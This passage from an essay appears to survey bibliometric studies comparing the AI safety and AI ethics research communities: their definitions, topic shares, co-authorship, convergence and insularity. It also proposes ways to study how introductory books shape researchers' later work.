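Which papers count as safety research also depends on the definition used. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, most of which Roytburg and Miller also covered. Their definition of safety was narrower, centred on highly capable systems and the risks of misalignment, misuse and loss of control. They could match 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, and only 27.3% of these met the narrower definition. The two studies agreed closely on which papers to classify as ethics.

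Much of the difference comes from work on robustness and explainability. A paper on making an image classifier cope with blurry photographs could count as safety in the broader scheme, but Silva and Oduro would label it reliability. We therefore can't infer much from the 83.1% about whether people who study runaway agents write papers with people who study fairness. Researchers on agentic risk could be more or less isolated than the figure suggests.

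The relative size of the safety and ethics fields depends on how they are defined. Roytburg and Miller found about as many safety papers as ethics papers, while Silva and Oduro found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. By their count, safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics, which had stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

Of the safety papers, 761 (35%) were mainly about interpretability and 37 (1.7%) about agent foundations, shares similar to those in the job data. AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk had only 28 papers between them, partly because each paper was counted under just one main topic. Starter courses, by contrast, give control and evaluations whole units. Someone who learned about AI safety from BlueDot would therefore get a different impression of what the field works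 on than someone who browsed conference proceedings.

Silva and Oduro examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers named a Black community in its abstract, and only eight mentioned race. They acknowledge that this is partly because, under the definition, most work on social bias counts as ethics, so they also checked the wording of abstracts separately from the labels. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. One paper in the ethics group found that alignment training harmed racialised users. A newcomer who searched for "AI safety" would probably never find it, although a definition that merged safety and ethics would put it near the centre of the subject.

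### Four ways to treat the other field

A field can have few shared authors with its neighbour and still take its ideas seriously. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 3,555 papers and described four ways of engaging with the other side:

- radical confrontation, in which a paper attacks the other field's position and takes nothing from it;
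- disengagement, in which it carries on as though the other field did not exist;
- compartmentalised coexistence, in which it sets both fields' concerns side by side without dealing with the tensions between them;
- critical bridging, in which it works on a problem the fields share while accepting that some disagreements will remain.

Bender and Hanna are good examples of confrontation, and Christian's book is arguably an example of critical bridging. Confrontation at least makes disagreements visible, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that it can be useful where compromise would shield companies from criticism. But they prefer critical bridging, and think that joint doctoral programmes and shared peer review standards might encourage it.

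A language model scored each safety and ethics paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged, and about 160 fell into the other three modes. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field or its literature.

The 95.4% figure makes the divide between the two fields look worse than it is. A paper got the lowest engagement score unless it discussed the other field as a field, even if it borrowed that field's methods. Someone proposing a new measure of fairness has little reason to bring up superintelligence, just as most papers on heart disease presumably don't discuss their relationship to cancer research. Open disputes between the fields also tend to take place in books, podcasts and forum posts, which this collection of papers mostly leaves out.

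To find out which problems the fields share, one of the two authors read titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three categories of risk, from a list of 60 for ethics or 56 for safety. In a second round, papers could get categories from either list, so that an ethics paper about jailbreaks, for example, would show up as an overlap.

Only ethics papers much discussed software that manages workers or people who cannot appeal an automated decision, and only safety papers much discussed agents that improve themselves or tamper with their own rewards. Ethics researchers often involved the people affected by a system in its design, which safety researchers almost never did.

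But the two fields shared many concerns, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, misuse, and models that fail when conditions change. Both also tried to work out what people value and how to get an AI system to respect it, which is close to Christian's definition of alignment. Both were interested in interpretability, though for different purposes.

The safety half of the collection is again very broad. It includes work from 35 laboratories and research groups, among them Google Research and Meta. The randomly chosen example for "malicious deepfake" is a technical paper on generating images faster. The collection would count a newcomer who wrote such a paper as a safety researcher, though they might not see themselves as one.

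### Closer in topic, still apart in person

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety and ethics papers became more alike over the years. They used a model that turns each document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for documents with similar meanings, and measured how closely the lists, treated as vectors, pointed in the same direction. Most of the change came from safety papers, which moved closer to the average ethics paper, while ethics papers did not move towards safety in the same way.

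This is compatible with Roytburg and Miller's divide. Researchers in the two fields can both start writing about flattering chatbots without working together, as the people who study reward models and evaluation metrics seem to have done. Both fields now experiment on the same language models, so it is unsurprising that their subjects have grown closer. Safety researchers may also have listened to their critics. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes safety research as broadening into governance and the study of whole systems after complaints that it sidelined AI's effects on society.

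Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves raise a more mundane explanation, that researchers increasingly write with the help of AI, which may be making their prose more uniform. The evidence for this is reasonably good. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) used a difference-in-differences analysis and found that revision with GPT made the styles of different groups of researchers converge. *More of the same?* (2026) found that a growing share of scientific papers contain passages similar in meaning to recent work, and that this share increased most as researchers adopted language models. If papers in general are becoming more alike, safety and ethics papers would converge even if neither field had changed its subject.

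One could check this by measuring how much more similar safety papers have become to papers on an unrelated topic, such as protein folding. If similarity to ethics papers rose by 0.06 and similarity to protein folding papers rose by 0.05, only 0.01 of the increase for ethics would remain to be explained.

Safety may have moved while ethics did not because safety research changed more, which seems a likelier explanation than AI-assisted writing. According to Silva and Oduro, safety research shifted towards attacking and constraining language models, while the mix of topics in ethics remained stable. Papers about chatbots naturally share more vocabulary with papers about people than papers about simulated robots do.

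Researchers can share a vocabulary without sharing concerns, though. Silva and Oduro found that 10.6% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups in 2020–22, and 11.3% in 2023–25. They used a different collection and a narrower definition, so this doesn't refute the convergence. But if safety researchers had taken up the concerns of AI ethics, that share should have risen by more than 0.7 percentage points.

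Separate communities also don't prove that the fields have incompatible aims. Two groups may rarely write papers together because their goals conflict, or because they go to different conferences. Jha and colleagues make this point against Roytburg and Miller, whose proposals for unifying the fields they consider premature. They slightly misdescribe Roytburg and Miller's study as being about citations rather than co-authorship, but their objection applies to both.

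### Is AI safety unusually insular?

Critics complain that the safety community is distant from universities and the public as well as from AI ethics. In Transformer, Celia Ford described researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and socialise with one another, get money from the same few donors, and often publish on LessWrong before anywhere else. The AI professor David Krueger has collected the reasons they give for avoiding academic conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

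There are decent arguments for working this way. Someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years can't wait months for a conference to accept a paper, and academic reviewing in computer science is often poor. Hiring someone you already know is also quicker. Alex Altair, who was choosing members of a new research team, told Ford that a stranger from the internet takes much more vetting.

Part of the harm is to the research itself. Specialists in language processing told Ford that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group of researchers warned that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers on scheming AI, and compared this to the 1970s, when people who badly wanted apes to use language saw evidence of it everywhere. A newcomer who learns the subject only from these authors would have trouble spotting such a mistake.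 Ford's criticism is somewhat more credible because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the donors she describes.

But insularity is common in computing. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) scored how widely the citations in about 77,000 natural language processing papers were spread across academic fields. The score fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest on record, and fewer than 8% of citations went to linguistics. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that language processing, machine learning and computer vision each cite their own papers 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as would be expected by chance, even though they are neighbouring subjects with no ideological quarrel. Any claim that the safety community is exceptionally closed needs a comparison of this kind, and neither of the studies of safety and ethics provides one.

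How closed the community is also depends on which outsiders are meant. About 97% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified appeared at mainstream machine-learning and language conferences, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences. Other engineers can therefore easily come across published safety research, but people who attend only ethics conferences see almost none of it. The data don't include forum posts, where the community is probably most insular.

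Suggested remedies vary as much as the complaints. Navaie would accept a tight community but require it to document its work well enough for outsiders to challenge. One reader's reply to Ford in Transformer made the more modest proposal that researchers who leave the governance side of a problem to others should at least work out who those others are. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, says the field has traditionally excluded the public "by design" and suggests that people's existing economic worries could lead them to take extinction seriously. If that is right, an introduction that opens with jobs or unfair software might recruit more people to work on agentic risk than one that opens with superintelligence.

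### What a citation of an introduction would mean

Nobody seems to have published a study of who cites the popular introductions to alignment. A raw citation count for *Superintelligence* or *The Alignment Problem* would not be a substitute, because authors cite books for many reasons. Roytburg and Miller cite both *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as well as a talk by a critic who thinks AI is dangerous for other reasons. They were describing a dispute, so we can't tell from their bibliography which side, if either, influenced their choice of subject. Silva and Oduro cite the *International AI Safety Report* partly to show that company safety frameworks omit racial harm.

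Citation counts could also overstate the influence of surveys and miss that of courses. A survey like Ji and colleagues' is easy to cite, and a researcher might add it to the first paragraph of a paper without having learned anything from it. Hardly anyone cites a podcast or a discussion group. Someone who discovered sparse autoencoders on a BlueDot course would cite the original papers on them, as would someone who had never heard of BlueDot.

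Researchers could learn more by following people from their first paper. They might take everyone whose first paper on safety or ethics appeared at one of these conferences between 2021 and 2023, and record whether it cited Christian, Bostrom, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* or another introduction. Three years later, someone who hadn't seen those citations would classify what each person was working on. Because labels matter so much, that person should classify the work twice, once with a broad definition of safety and once with a narrow one.

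A study should compare similar people, ideally students of the same supervisor who cited different introductions. If 30% of those who cited Christian and 20% of those who cited Bostrom later worked on fairness, the study would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Supervisors often write part of a student's paper and may have added the citation themselves. One way to check for this is to look at the supervisor's earlier papers. Christian's book came out in 2020, so it can't have affected what a supervisor published in 2018. If a citation of the book predicts the supervisor's old topics as well as it predicts the student's new ones, it probably reflects the laboratory's existing interests.

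Even a well-run study of co-authorship and citations would miss people who left research, and it would not measure the influence of courses and podcasts. To study that influence, researchers would have to ask first-time authors about it or, with participants' consent, match course records to later publications. BlueDot's 2022 participants would be a good group to start with, since those who went into research have had four years to publish.
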